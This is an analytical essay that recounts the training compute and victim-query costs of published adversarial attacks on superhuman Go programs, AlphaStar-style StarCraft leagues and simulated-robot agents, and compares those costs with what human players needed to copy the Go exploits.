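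Against attacks that keep working as KataGo searches more, the extra compute is out of proportion to the benefit. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so KataGo would need over six days for its 150 moves in a 300-move game, and it would still lose most games to the original adversary. At the same speed, a billion visits would take more than four days for one move. When ELF OpenGo played top professionals, it used about a hundredth as much search per move as the ten-million-visit test.

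More search by the victim also increases the compute needed to train the attacker. The atari adversary needed slightly more than four times the compute to beat a victim with four times the visits. An attacker can avoid much of this extra compute by training against a victim with a shallow search, if the exploit also works against a deeper search, as it did for the big and ninth adversaries.

Go programmers have already solved a similar problem without more search. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board. Each side has only one sensible move at every step, and the outcome can depend on a stone dozens of moves away. Wang and colleagues note that Go programs still misread ladders even with thousands of visits per move. KataGo's developer wrote a separate routine that works out ladders and passes the answer to the network. Changing the network can also help. Ju and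 colleagues report that their network with transformer blocks predicted ladder outcomes correctly 80% of the time, compared with 59% for the purely convolutional one.

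## Exploiters in StarCraft

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. They act in real time rather than in turns, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, picks its actions straight from its network without searching ahead, so users can't protect it by letting it search longer, as they can with KataGo. Its developers instead included attackers in its training. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a league of twelve agents, nine of which train to find weaknesses in the others.

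### How the league works

StarCraft strategies often beat one another in a circle, so an agent that trains only against its latest self can cycle through them without improving. Vinyals and colleagues therefore saved frozen copies of every agent throughout training, and the agents trained against these copies as well as against each other. By the end there were almost 900 copies. All twelve agents started from networks trained to imitate human players in 971,000 recorded games.

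| Type of agent | Number | Main opponents | When it adds a frozen copy | When it restarts from the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one per race | Current main agents and all frozen copies | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3, one per race | Current main agents | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
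| League exploiter | 6, two per race | All frozen copies | On beating every copy in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After a copy, with 25% probability |

The three races, Terran, Protoss and Zerg, have different units and call for different strategies. Only AlphaStar's main agents play in public. The exploiters can specialise in a single trick, even one that would lose to most opponents.

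A main agent plays 35% of its games as self-play and most of the rest against frozen copies. It meets a given copy with a probability proportional to

(1 − w)^p

where w is the agent's win rate against that copy and p, a positive constant, sets how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. A copy that always loses gets no more games. Without this weighting, a main agent could lose every game to one exploiter among hundreds of copies and still have an excellent average.

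A main exploiter that wins less than 20% of its games against the current main agents plays about half its games against their earlier copies. Each copy is weighted by w(1 − w), where w is the exploiter's win rate against it, so the weighting favours copies the exploiter beats half the time. Wang and colleagues' curriculum for their Go adversary was also meant to provide opponents of suitable difficulty.

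### One exploiter's share of the compute

Each agent trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's third-generation TPU chips, or 1,408 TPU-days. The league took 12 times as much, about 16,900 TPU-days. Each exploiter used 8.3% of that total, and the nine exploiters together used 75%.

DeepMind fixed the 8.3% in advance by giving every agent the same hardware. It therefore doesn't depend on how many games the exploiters won, and it doesn't measure the same thing as the ratios for Go. An exploiter used 8.3% of the league's compute, but exactly as much as the main agent it attacked.

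The exploiters' task was also different because the main agents kept learning during the attacks, partly by playing frozen copies of the exploiters. A weakness could therefore disappear before an exploiter had learned to use it.

The exploiters had the advantage in other respects. They started from an imitation network that ranked above 84% of human players on the game's official online ladder, whereas Wang and colleagues' adversary started from random weights. During training, each agent also used what its opponent could see to estimate who would win, which goes beyond the black-box access that Gleave and colleagues assumed.

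One attempt by a main exploiter is a closer analogue to a Go attack, because the exploiter starts afresh after each attempt. An attempt can last at most 4 billion steps, which take 22 hours, or 30 TPU-days, at the reported speed of about 50,000 steps per second. That is about 2% of a main agent's training and less than 0.2% of the league's. A successful attempt could use less. Vinyals and colleagues don't report how many attempts reached the 70% mark.

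*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes ROA-Star, an agent that Tencent trained for 50 days in a league of one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, each on 64 V100 chips. The main exploiter had at most 400 million steps per attempt, which is 0.9% of the main agent's training, or about 27 V100 GPU-days. It produced 113 frozen copies. It would have produced about 110 if it had used its full allowance every time, so it can't often have reached a 70% win rate early. Most of the attempts probably failed, unless the exploiter often succeeded just before reaching the limit.

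Both calculations leave out the CPUs that ran the games. ROA-Star used 4,600 CPU cores per agent, so the CPUs accounted for a substantial part of the total compute.

### Whether exploiters make the main agents harder to exploit

Vinyals and colleagues tested the exploiters' contribution by training smaller leagues without them. These experiments used one map and one race, Protoss, and stopped after 10 billion steps.

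| League | Rating of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance is their measure of exploitability. Imagine two leagues, A and B, that play each other, with each free to choose how often to send out each of its players. If M is the table of win rates between A's players and B's, the measure is

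**a**ᵀ M **b**

where **a** and **b** are the two leagues' mixes of players at the Nash equilibrium.

The increase from 6% to 62% describes the whole league, including its exploiters. A league with more specialists has more ways to counter an opponent, so its score could rise even if its main agents were as easy to exploit as before. The main agents' own rating rose by 284 points, but it comes from games against a fixed set of test opponents. Measuring robustness as Tseng and colleagues define it would require freezing each league's main agents and training new attackers against them, and the paper reports no such test.

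The exploiters learned specialised strategies. Among the Protoss players of the full league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. Each player in a cycle had to beat the next at least 70% of the time. Main agents contributed perhaps 30% of the frozen copies, so if agent type made no difference to which cycles formed, nearly 3% of them, or some 80,000, would contain only main agents.

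The main exploiters' results got worse over the 44 days. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents had become robust. But exploiters can also fail because they stop finding weaknesses that remain, and there is fairly good evidence that this happens.

Huang and colleagues re-implemented AlphaStar's league and trained it for 10 days on the same hardware as ROA-Star. Its exploiters became less able to beat the main agent in the same way. The researchers then had the main agent play 100 games against every player in both leagues. It won 1% of games against its toughest opponent, while ROA-Star's main agent, after the same 10 days, won 44% against its own toughest opponent. So the AlphaStar-style agent had at least one severe weakness even as its own exploiters were becoming less able to beat it. The re-implemented league was much smaller than DeepMind's, and the original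 may not have been this fragile.

ROA-Star's exploiters did better because most of them had a narrower goal. Some started from the main agent's current weights and refined a strategy that the main agent was already winning with. Others started from the imitation network and learned to follow an opening plan that the main agent had hardly tried. An exploiter without such a goal has to search the whole space of strategies, which gets harder as the opponent improves.

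How much an attacker learns also depends on technical choices unrelated to the victim. In one of Vinyals and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained against ten frozen league exploiters won 82% of its games when its value estimates used the opponent's observations, and 22% when they did not. Someone who had tried only the weaker version might have concluded that these opponents were hard to beat.

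### Attacks on research agents

Researchers have attacked frozen StarCraft agents, but those agents were far weaker than AlphaStar. Guo and colleagues, whose robot attacks are described above, trained their own victim with PPO in 2021. It played only Zerg against Zerg, and they used a small map meant for training because a full-sized one needed more compute than they had. The victim chose among 165 ready-made actions, each combining several of the game's basic operations.

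This victim won more than 94% of its games against each of seven built-in bots. AlphaStar's imitation network, after some extra training on games that strong players had won, beat the strongest of those bots in 96% of Protoss games on a normal map. The finished AlphaStar is rated about 2,350 points above the imitation network, so under the ladder's rating formula it should win practically every game against that network.

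Guo and colleagues' attack ran for 1.05 million timesteps and won 98% of games on average over six runs, compared with 31% for Gleave and colleagues' method. Guo and colleagues don't give the victim's training steps or compute, so we can't calculate the ratio of the attacker's training to the victim's.

Most of the gap between the two methods came from the rewards. The game rewarded agents not only for the result but also for killing enemies and collecting resources, and an adversary that maximises only its own reward can earn these extra rewards without hurting the victim. When Guo and colleagues removed them, both methods reached 98%. Their own method then needed about 1.6 million steps to level off instead of 0.8 million, so the extra rewards roughly halved the number of training steps for an attacker that could use them properly.

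It is doubtful that the 98% reflects an exploit in the sense of the Go attacks. Several of Guo and colleagues' own tests suggest that the adversary had simply become the better player:

- Blinding the victim to the adversary barely helped. The victim won or drew 2% of games before and 24% after, a much smaller gain than in You Shall Not Pass or Kick and Defend.
- The adversary also won or drew 92% of games against another agent that it had never trained against.
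- An adversary that trained only against a mediocre victim, the product of a shorter self-play run, won or drew 90% of games against the well-trained one.

The two strong agents were trained with the same method and might share a flaw, which would explain some of this. But the retraining results also suggest that the victim was undertrained, because it improved so much at ordinary StarCraft. Guo and colleagues trained it for another 2.2 million steps on an equal mix of adversarial and ordinary games. It then won or drew 89% of games against the adversary, and its win rate against an ordinary opponent rose from 46% to 83%. KataGo, by contrast, got slightly worse at normal Go when Tseng and colleagues trained it against adversaries.

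Retraining the victim in StarCraft took twice as many steps as the attack, the reverse of the pattern in Go. As with the robots, how well retraining protected the victim depended on which attack it had trained against. A victim retrained against the older method's adversary won or drew only 4% of games against the newer method's adversary.

In *PATROL*, their 2023 paper on defences, Guo and colleagues tested agents trained towards a Nash equilibrium. These agents won about 75% of StarCraft games against agents trained by ordinary self-play. The paper also tested two attacks, each run for about 1.05 million steps: Gleave and colleagues' method, and Wu and colleagues' method, which disturbs the victim's actions. Against the equilibrium-trained agents, neither attack won as often on average as the opponent the victim had trained with, which won about half its games. Against self-play victims,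 Gleave and colleagues' method won more often than that opponent.

This is encouraging for the defence, but both attacks had a fixed and fairly small budget. The defended agents were also better players than the self-play agents, so some of their resistance may come from general skill. For the robot games, Guo and colleagues could check their agents against ones that other researchers had released, but they found no such agents for StarCraft.

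### What people found

People have beaten much stronger agents than these without training a network. In December 2018, a preliminary AlphaStar beat two professionals, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and Dario "TLO" Wünsch, 5–0 each, although TLO was not playing his usual race. This version could see more than one screen of the map at once and had looser limits on how fast it could act. In January 2019, MaNa beat a prototype that had to move a camera around the map as people do.

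MaNa won by repeated harassment, which in StarCraft means raiding the opponent's base with a small force to do damage and distract them. The same tactic kept working, which suggests a real weakness, because a professional would have adapted after the first raid or two. But this was a single game against an early prototype, and MaNa had already had five games to study related agents.

The finished AlphaStar played on Battle.net, the game's official online service, later in 2019. Its ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg put it above 99.8% of ranked players, but it was not superhuman. TLO's rating was 6,336, higher than all three, and by the ladder's formula a player with that rating should beat AlphaStar's Zerg agent about 81% of the time.

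These ratings are weak evidence of how easy AlphaStar is to exploit. It played under anonymous accounts against whoever the service matched it with, so opponents had no chance to study it. During the middle round of testing, its identity leaked after 50 games, and the researchers stopped the round. For the last round, they spread the games over several accounts to make it harder to recognise. Vinyals and colleagues say that these conditions don't directly measure how AlphaStar would cope with repeated play.

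Even so, Huang and colleagues found weaknesses in AlphaStar's play from the published recordings. Some opponents beat it easily with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds defensive towers next to the opponent's base in the first minutes of the game. A player can detect this by sending a unit to scout early, but AlphaStar rarely did. Its developers had included a cannon rush among the opponents they used to test the main agents.

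The opponents who won these games presumably didn't know they were playing AlphaStar, so they wouldn't have prepared for it specifically. Huang and colleagues list 14 Protoss-versus-Protoss games between AlphaStar and amateurs, of which AlphaStar lost three. Even a robust player loses some games to a surprise opening, so three losses don't show that the cannon rush would work every time.

The best evidence on repeated play comes from ROA-Star. Three professionals, ranked 19th, 25th and 39th among Protoss players worldwide, each played it 20 times on one map, in two sessions a week apart. They could watch recordings of their games during breaks, and Huang and colleagues encouraged them to look for weaknesses in the AI. Two chose to be paid 150 yuan for a win and 50 for a loss.

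ROA-Star was ahead of all three players early on, but its win rate fell as they learned. It finished with 10 wins in 20 games against each of two players and 12 in 20 against the third. It also won one best-of-three match and lost another against herO, who was then ranked second. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that beat it consistently, which is fair for 20 games. They also call the agent superhuman, but a roughly even record against players outside the top 15 doesn't support that.

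Each professional played for a little over three hours, at about ten minutes a game. The AI's win rates were still drifting down when the games ended, so it is quite possible that another 20 games would have exposed a decisive weakness. By contrast, an amateur trying to exploit a Go program can practise against it for weeks.

### Agents of 2025 and 2026

Recent StarCraft research has mostly moved to agents that use language models, and these are much weaker than AlphaStar. *JEV-Star* (2026) reports that an agent with GPT-6 as its planner won all four of its games against built-in bots that don't cheat, including two against the strongest of them. AlphaStar's imitation network beat that bot 96% of the time. In *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026), an agent built on a small open model won 23 of 100 games against the same bot, up from 5 for the model alone.

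Two other papers also measure ordinary playing strength. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) tests its agent against the next two weaker bots, and *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) ranks agents by their games against each other and against the bots. None of the four papers seems to include an attacker trained against a frozen agent. A built-in bot follows the same rules whoever it plays, so beating it doesn't show how an agent would do against an opponent trained to exploit that agent.

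As of late 2026, no one appears to have published how much compute it takes to train an attacker against AlphaStar or any superhuman StarCraft agent.

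## Recounting the costs and the queries on a common basis

The published ratios are based on different choices about what to count. In the table below, each attacker's figure covers all of its training, including that of any earlier adversary it started from. The figures for all KataGo victims come from Tseng and colleagues. Robot figures are in timesteps, and Go figures are in V100 GPU-days.

| Study and attack | Victim | Victim's training | Attacker's training | Ratio | Games won | Victim's visits |
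|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | Simulated robots | 680–1,360 million | 20 million | 1.5–2.9% | 86% (You Shall Not Pass) | No search |
| Wu and colleagues | Simulated robots | 680–1,360 million | 11 million | 0.8–1.6% | 50% (You Shall Not Pass) | No search |
| Guo and colleagues | Simulated robots | 680–1,360 million | 35 million | 2.6–5.1% | 80% (Kick and Defend) | No search |
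| Bui and colleagues | Simulated robots | 680–1,360 million | 35 million | 2.6–5.1% | 89% (Kick and Defend) | No search |
| Wang and colleagues, passing | KataGo, June 2022 | 21,681 | 20.4 | 0.09% | 99.9% | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues, cyclic | KataGo, June 2022 | 21,681 | 2,223 | 10.3% | 97% | 4,096 |
| Wang and colleagues, cyclic retrained | KataGo, May 2023 | 25,888 | 3,378 | 13.0% | 47% | 4,096 |
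| Tseng and colleagues, gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | 1,865 | 5.6% | 91% | 512 |
| Tseng and colleagues, continuous | KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | 4,476 | 13.4% | 65% | 4,096 |
| Tseng and colleagues, big | KataGo, May 2024 | 41,511 | 3,671 | 8.8% | 75% | 4,096 |
| Tseng and colleagues, ninth | Final victim of the nine rounds | 28,296 | 7,337 | 25.9% | 59% | 4,096 |
| Tseng and colleagues, atari | Final victim of the nine rounds | 28,296 | 1,401 | 5.0% | 81% | 512 |
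| Tseng and colleagues, stall | Final victim of the nine rounds | 28,296 | 2,434 | 8.6% | 91% | 512 |
| Tseng and colleagues, transformer | Transformer | 563 | 2,632 | 467% | 78% | 65,536 |

The attack on AlphaZero is missing because its paper doesn't report how long the training ran. StarCraft is missing because Guo and colleagues did not publish how much compute they used to train their victim, and because the exploiters in AlphaStar's league attacked agents that were still learning.

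The rows are not directly comparable. An attack with a compute ratio of 5% that works at 512 visits achieves less than one with a ratio of 13% that works at 4,096. The ratios also depend on accounting choices, one of which changes a ratio by more than a factor of ten.

### Two estimates for the same network

The table gives 10% for the cyclic attack, while Wang and colleagues published 14%. Both figures use 2,223 GPU-days for the attacker, but the table uses a different estimate of KataGo's compute.

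Wang and colleagues calculated their figure of 15,881 GPU-days by scaling up the 6,730 GPU-days recorded on the developer's own hardware in proportion to the training data. Volunteers' machines had increased that data from 1,229 million to 2,899 million rows (each row is one recorded position). The researchers therefore assumed that the volunteers' rows took as much compute as the earlier ones, about 5.5 GPU-days per million.

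Tseng and colleagues corrected the cost per row in two ways. The first 38.5 days of the recorded run used small networks, which make rows cheap, so they took only the last 118.5 days, when the networks were about as large as the volunteers' ones. Those days used 5,451 GPU-days for 761 million rows, or 7.165 per million. The volunteers' games also used more search. KataGo searches some moves thoroughly and others quickly, and the thorough searches had gone from 1,000 visits to 1,500 and the quick ones from 200 to 250. The researchers added 25% for this, which gives

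6,730 + 1,669.4 × 7.165 × 1.25 ≈ 21,680 GPU-days

The second estimate is better because it compares networks of similar size, but it may still be too low. The 25% matches the increase in the quick searches, while the thorough ones grew by 50%. Using 50% throughout would put the network at about 24,700 GPU-days and the attack at 9.0% of that. The estimate could instead be too high if the volunteers' machines reused stored evaluations more often than the developer's had.

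With the later estimate, the passing attack falls from 0.13% to 0.09%. The early version of the cyclic adversary that won 65% of games at 4,096 visits falls from 4.7% to 3.5%, and the one that won 94% falls from 7.6% to 5.6%.

After March 2023 the volunteers' games used more search again, and Tseng and colleagues raised the upward adjustment in their formula from 25% to 75%. The formula reproduces their figures for the 2022 and 2023 networks, but for the May 2024 network it gives about 38,340 GPU-days, while they list 41,511. Using the lower number would raise the big adversary's ratio from 8.8% to 9.6%.

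The attacker's compute figures are also estimates. Wang and colleagues trained the cyclic adversary on four types of chip, none of them a V100, and converted the training time to V100 GPU-days by measuring how fast each type produced games. For example, they counted one day on an A6000 as 1.704 V100 GPU-days. A 10% error in that factor would shift every ratio for KataGo's own networks by 10%.

The conversion also depends on how well the researchers had set up each chip. Tseng and colleagues used some H100s to train the gift and ninth adversaries. H100s are much faster than A6000s, but the researchers had not tuned their software for them and counted a day on an H100 as only 0.369 of a day on an A6000. A GPU-day in these papers therefore reflects the number of games produced more than the hardware an attacker would have to rent.

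### Full cost and added cost

Eight of the Go adversaries began as copies of earlier ones. For each of these, the next table lists separately what it inherited and what its own training added.

| Adversary | Full cost | Added cost | Full cost, share of victim's | Added cost, share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic retrained | 3,378 | 1,155 | 13.0% | 4.5% |
| Gift | 1,865 | 1,697 | 5.6% | 5.1% |
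| Continuous | 4,476 | 1,098 | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Big | 3,671 | 293 | 8.8% | 0.7% |
| Ninth | 7,337 | 1,005 | 25.9% | 3.6% |
| Atari | 1,401 | 1,237 | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Stall | 2,434 | 211 | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| Transformer | 2,632 | 409 | 467% | 73% |

Whether to count earlier training matters most for the big adversary. It took 3,671 GPU-days in total, of which 3,378 went into the retrained cyclic adversary it started from and 293 into new training. The ratio is 9% with the earlier training included and 0.7% without it.

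Someone starting from scratch needs at most the total compute. This is only an upper limit because the researchers did not plan a short training route, and much of the inherited training targeted other victims. Someone who already has the earlier adversary needs only the additional compute. That smaller figure does not bound training-compute robustness as Tseng and colleagues define it, because their definition counts all the compute needed to produce the adversary.

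The 0.7% also treats the two sides unequally. It compares the attacker's last round of training with all of the victim's training, although the May 2024 KataGo also inherited most of its training. A more even comparison could count both sides' training from June 2022, when the original victim and the original cyclic adversary were already trained. By May 2024 KataGo had used another 19,830 GPU-days, and the line of adversaries leading to the big adversary had used another 1,448, or 7.3% as much. That seems fairer than 0.7%, though most of KataGo's extra training was for playing better Go and very little was for defence.

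### A victim's cost that includes its attackers

The final victim of the nine rounds of attack and defence took 28,296 GPU-days to produce. Training the network itself took 21,963 of these, with 21,681 for the June 2022 KataGo it started from and 282 for its defensive training. The rest went to the adversaries it trained against, with 2,223 for the original cyclic adversary and 4,109 for those of the first eight rounds.

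Including the adversaries' compute in the victim's total is reasonable, because the victim could not have learned its defence without them. But the same 6,332 GPU-days also make up 86% of the ninth adversary's total, so most of the numerator of the 26% ratio is also in its denominator. Counting this shared compute only towards the attacker gives a ratio of 33%, and removing it from both totals gives 4.6%.

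The choice of total matters less for an attacker that had no part in the nine rounds. The atari adversary's compute was 5.0% of the larger total and 6.4% of the smaller one. This difference would explain why Tseng and colleagues give both "less than 5%" and 6% for this adversary in different parts of their paper.

They do not treat KataGo's own defended networks in the same way. The May 2024 network trained on positions from the original cyclic, gift and continuous adversaries, but its 41,511 GPU-days exclude the compute used to produce those adversaries. Adding that compute, with shared ancestors counted once, would raise the victim's total to about 47,700 GPU-days and lower the big adversary's ratio from 8.8% to 7.7%. KataGo's developer got these attacks from other people's research, so the lower total covers only the compute he used, while the higher one covers all the compute that went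 into the defence.

### Victims that trained for longer than they needed

The ratio of the attacker's training compute to the victim's falls when the developer trains the victim for longer, even if the victim becomes no harder to attack. The big adversary's 3,671 GPU-days would be 17% rather than 9% if measured against the June 2022 KataGo.

In 2019, KataGo beat ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero after only 513 GPU-days of training, and ELF OpenGo had already won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. KataGo's June 2022 network had used 42 times as much compute. The cyclic adversary took 4.3 times as much compute as the whole 2019 training run, and even the first version known to win most games at 4,096 visits took 1.5 times as much. By this measure, reliably beating a superhuman Go program took more compute than building one.

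Despite that comparison, the attack was a reasonable use of compute, because the 2019 program would rarely beat the network that the adversary defeats. Relative to the June 2022 network without search, Wang and colleagues rate a network comparable to the 2019 program, searching 1,600 positions, about 823 Elo points higher, and the June 2022 network with 512 visits about 1,762 points higher. By the standard Elo formula, the 2019 program would win about one game in 220 against the June 2022 network at 512 visits. It would win even less often at 4,096 visits, where the adversary wins 97% of games.

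Nobody has measured how much compute it would take to train an attack specifically against the 2019 network. It might take far less than 2,223 GPU-days, because each training game would need less compute with the smaller network, so the figure of 4.3 times does not measure that network's relative robustness.

At the other extreme is the transformer, which was trained with so little compute that its attacker used 467% as much. It lost 78% of its games at 65,536 visits, although the 467% figure would make it by far the most robust victim in the table. Even the compute added by the attack, 73% of the victim's, looks high mainly because the victim's training used so little. The attack added 409 GPU-days, fewer than most of the other attacks did.

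### Failed runs and idealised costs

Nearly every figure so far covers only one successful run. For the robot attacks, Gleave and colleagues reported the best of five runs against each victim. Counting all five raises the attacker's training from 20 to 100 million timesteps, or from 1.5–2.9% to 7.4–14.7% of the victim's.

The researchers also chose their training settings partly by hand and partly by trying 100 random combinations. If every trial had run for the full 20 million timesteps, the search would have used 2 billion timesteps, more than any victim's entire training. Divided among the 11 victims in the four games, that is about 180 million each, or 13% to 27% of a victim's training. This is a deliberately high guess, because trials can be cut short, but it shows that "less than 3%" is the compute needed to repeat the attack with known settings, and that discovering the attack took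 more.

The Go papers mention many runs that their totals leave out:

- Wang and colleagues ran early experiments against an older KataGo network, and trained the adversary that exploited only their own patch.
- Tseng and colleagues tried starting an adversary from KataGo's own weights. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, and they gave up.
- To choose the mix of games for the nine rounds, they generated 80 million steps' worth of games against the cyclic adversary and tested ten different proportions.
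- They tried 21 designs for the transformer before choosing one.
- They trained the continuous adversary beyond the version they tested, and the total stops at that version.

The papers don't report compute for most of this. The stall adversary's 97 million steps took 211 GPU-days, so runs of this length would probably add hundreds of GPU-days to the attackers' compute.

Some totals are lower than the compute the researchers actually used. The ninth adversary's total counts the first of the nine attacks at an idealised 238 GPU-days, but that attack took 703. Using 703 raises the ratio only from 25.9% to 27.1%.

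The transformer's ratio changes much more. A poor choice of number format slowed both the transformer and its attacker, so the victim actually took 1,247 GPU-days and the attacker's added training took 711, compared with published figures of 563 and 409. Using the actual figures lowers the ratio from 467% to 235%, because the mistake wasted more compute on the victim's side. The published figures are idealised, which makes them the useful ones for judging what an attack requires, but they don't record the compute that was actually used.

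The full cost of development would include labour as well as chips. Eleven researchers wrote the first Go paper and five wrote the second, including a Go expert who studied games by hand. KataGo's developer also spent hours adding positions to its training by hand. The totals also leave out CPUs, and Tseng and colleagues used 16 CPU cores for every GPU. KataGo's total starts with what its developer calls the third major run, so it excludes at least two earlier runs.

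The attackers also saved work by reusing the training code, network design, hand-made input features and archived earlier versions of KataGo, the program they were attacking. If a program's developer had published none of this, a team attacking it would have to write or do without most of it. For the passing attack, which used 20 GPU-days, salaries must have exceeded the cost of computing many times over. No paper gives enough detail to calculate a ratio of development costs, and there is no reason to expect it to be close to the compute ratio.

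### Games instead of compute

The cyclic adversary trained on 1.01 million games, 1.8% of the 56.6 million KataGo trained on. The same training run used 4.6% as many training steps as KataGo and 10% as much compute, or 14% on the older estimate.

Counting games can overstate how much compute an attack used relative to KataGo. The passing adversary played 91,800 games, or 0.16% of KataGo's number, but used 0.09% of KataGo's compute. Its victim played without search, so each game took less compute than one of KataGo's self-play games, which averaged about 33 seconds of V100 time by the later estimate.

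Compute is the right measure of the resources an attack needs if the attacker can run the victim on their own machines. If the victim runs on its owner's server, the number of games and requests may matter more.

### How many queries the attacks used

A victim query is one request to the victim for an output. Queries are easy to count for the robots, because the victim acts once per timestep. Each adversary of Gleave and colleagues used 20 million queries, and the five attempts together used 100 million. Bui and colleagues used 35 million. Their adversary also plays practice games against an imitator, a network that copies the victim, but these games need no further queries.

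In Go, the adversary queries the victim for a move on each of the victim's turns, and queries the victim's network during its own search to predict replies. Neither paper reports how many queries of each kind this takes, but the published settings allow an estimate.

KataGo's training code takes about four training steps for each recorded position, and it records one position for each of the adversary's moves. The cyclic adversary trained for 545 million steps, so it made about

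545 million / 4 ≈ 136 million moves

or 135 per game. With the victim's replies, that means games of about 270 moves, which is plausible. The game described earlier, in which the ring was lost at move 189, lasted 298. The victim also made about 136 million moves. About half of the adversary's 600 visits per move fall on the victim's turns, so its search made

136 million × 300 ≈ 41 billion

further queries to the victim's network, or to the earlier versions of KataGo in the curriculum.

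The same method works for the other adversaries. The table covers only the training each one added. The figure for the passing adversary is based on the assumption that its games were as long as the cyclic adversary's, because Wang and colleagues report how many games it played but not how long they were.

| Attack | Moves requested from the victim | Network queries during search |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, one run | 20 million | None |
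| Passing | 12 million | 4 billion |
| Cyclic | 136 million | 41 billion |
| Gift | 163 million | 49 billion |
| Continuous | 158 million | 47 billion |
| Atari | 141 million | 42 billion |
| Big | 53 million | 16 billion |
| Stall | 24 million | 7 billion |

The attacks rank differently by queries than by compute. The gift adversary made more queries than the cyclic adversary but used less compute, because its victim never searched more than 512 positions per move in training. The big adversary used 13% as much compute as the cyclic one but 39% as many queries.

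The difference comes from the victim's own search, which takes compute even though the attacker doesn't request it position by position. For the cyclic attack, the victim used at most 256 visits per move for the first 498 million steps, or about 125 million moves. This search took no more than 32 billion evaluations, and probably far fewer, since much of the curriculum had no search. The last 47 million steps, or about 12 million moves, covered nine levels of search from 512 to 131,072 visits. If the adversary spent equal time at each level, the average was about 29,000 visits, and the victim's search in this phase took about 340 billion evaluations. With the adversary's 41 billion, the total is roughly 400 billion.

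The assumption of equal time is the weak point in the estimate of 400 billion visits, but the estimate can be checked against the compute used. In the later part of the recorded run, KataGo's self-play produced about 140,000 rows per V100 GPU-day, and most of those rows needed a search of 1,000 visits. Including the quick searches, that makes at least 140 million visits per GPU-day. At this speed, 2,223 GPU-days would cover about 310 billion visits, so the estimate is probably right to within a factor of two. The network itself would have run fewer times, because both programs store and reuse evaluations.

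The same check supports the figure for the passing attack. The attack's 20.4 GPU-days would cover about 3 billion visits, compared with the 4 billion estimated from its games.

### What a limit on queries would have prevented

A limit on queries would not have prevented any of the attacks on KataGo, because anyone can download the program and query it without the developer knowing. A limit only makes sense for a victim that runs on its owner's server.

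If KataGo had been such a program, even a cap of one million moves would have stopped every attack in the table as the researchers ran it. Training would also be impractically slow at an ordinary pace of play. Wang and colleagues' adversary played about 2,300 games in a month on a public Go server. At that rate, the passing attack would take more than three years to train and the cyclic attack about 37 years.

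These counts, like the compute figures, are upper bounds. The researchers had no reason to save queries, since each one used only computing time. The 41 billion queries made during search are the largest item and would be the easiest to cut. An owner who let people play games but not query the network directly would have blocked them, and an attacker could respond by training a model of the victim on its recorded moves and searching with that.

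Wang and colleagues propose this method but do not test it. They note that Bui and colleagues needed tens of millions of timesteps to imitate robots, and they expect Go to need more. The cyclic attack collected 136 million of KataGo's moves anyway, so that might be enough data. It is unclear whether the resulting model would predict KataGo's blunders well enough, because it would have to be accurate in exactly the positions where KataGo plays strangely.

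Restricting what people can query might work better than restricting how often they can query it. All these attacks began with weakened victims, either earlier networks or the final one with little or no search, and a commercial service need not offer either. In the fourth of the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues moved their adversary straight to a victim with 64 visits. The adversary won 3% of its games and showed no sign of improving. They went back to an easier opponent, but after more training the adversary still won only 5% at 64 visits. Starting again at 4 visits worked better. The gift adversary hardly learned even when its victim went from 4 visits to 8, so the researchers added the levels in between. An owner who always ran the program with deep search would have denied attackers these easier victims, though an attacker who already had a partly successful adversary might not need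 them.

Limiting queries to the target doesn't help much against an attack trained on a different program. The cyclic adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without having queried either program before playing it. An attacker who needs a single win would need about 16 games on average against Leela Zero and 28 against ELF OpenGo, which almost any query limit would allow. People who have learned the trick from published games need even less access to the target. If a hosted program resembles a downloadable one, the queries that matter are those the attacker makes to the downloadable program.

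## What human players can copy, and at what cost

The adversary that discovered the cyclic attack played a million training games. Kellin Pelrine, a Go player and co-author of both Go papers, learned the attack by studying records of those games, then beat several superhuman programs without computer help during play. Wang and colleagues call him a Go expert, while PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board game ever* describes him as a highly ranked amateur.

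Most of what we know about human players copying these attacks comes from the games of one player, who was working with the people who had built the adversary.

### One expert's results

On KGS, a public Go server, Pelrine played 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was then the strongest bot available there. He won 14. In the other game, according to *Human games*, he captured the ring as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

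He also gave the bot handicaps of 3, 5 and 9 stones, placed on the board before his first move, and won every time. A top human player with a nine-stone head start would be virtually certain to beat any opponent, human or computer.

Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. The KataGo network he beat was a newer one that its developer had trained for a tournament, and it was probably at least as strong as the June 2022 network that the adversary had trained against. The researchers don't report how many games he lost at this setting, so we know that the attack can work there but not how often. Against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, he won 6 of 9 games.

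These samples are small. If each game is an independent trial, the 95% interval for the true win rate is 68% to nearly 100% for 14 wins in 15 games, and 30% to 93% for 6 wins in 9. Even 30% is far above the adversary's 6.1% win rate against Leela Zero, though the adversary faced about ten times as much search. The gap is probably partly due to the adversary still predicting KataGo's moves when it played Leela Zero, while a person can look at what the opponent is doing.

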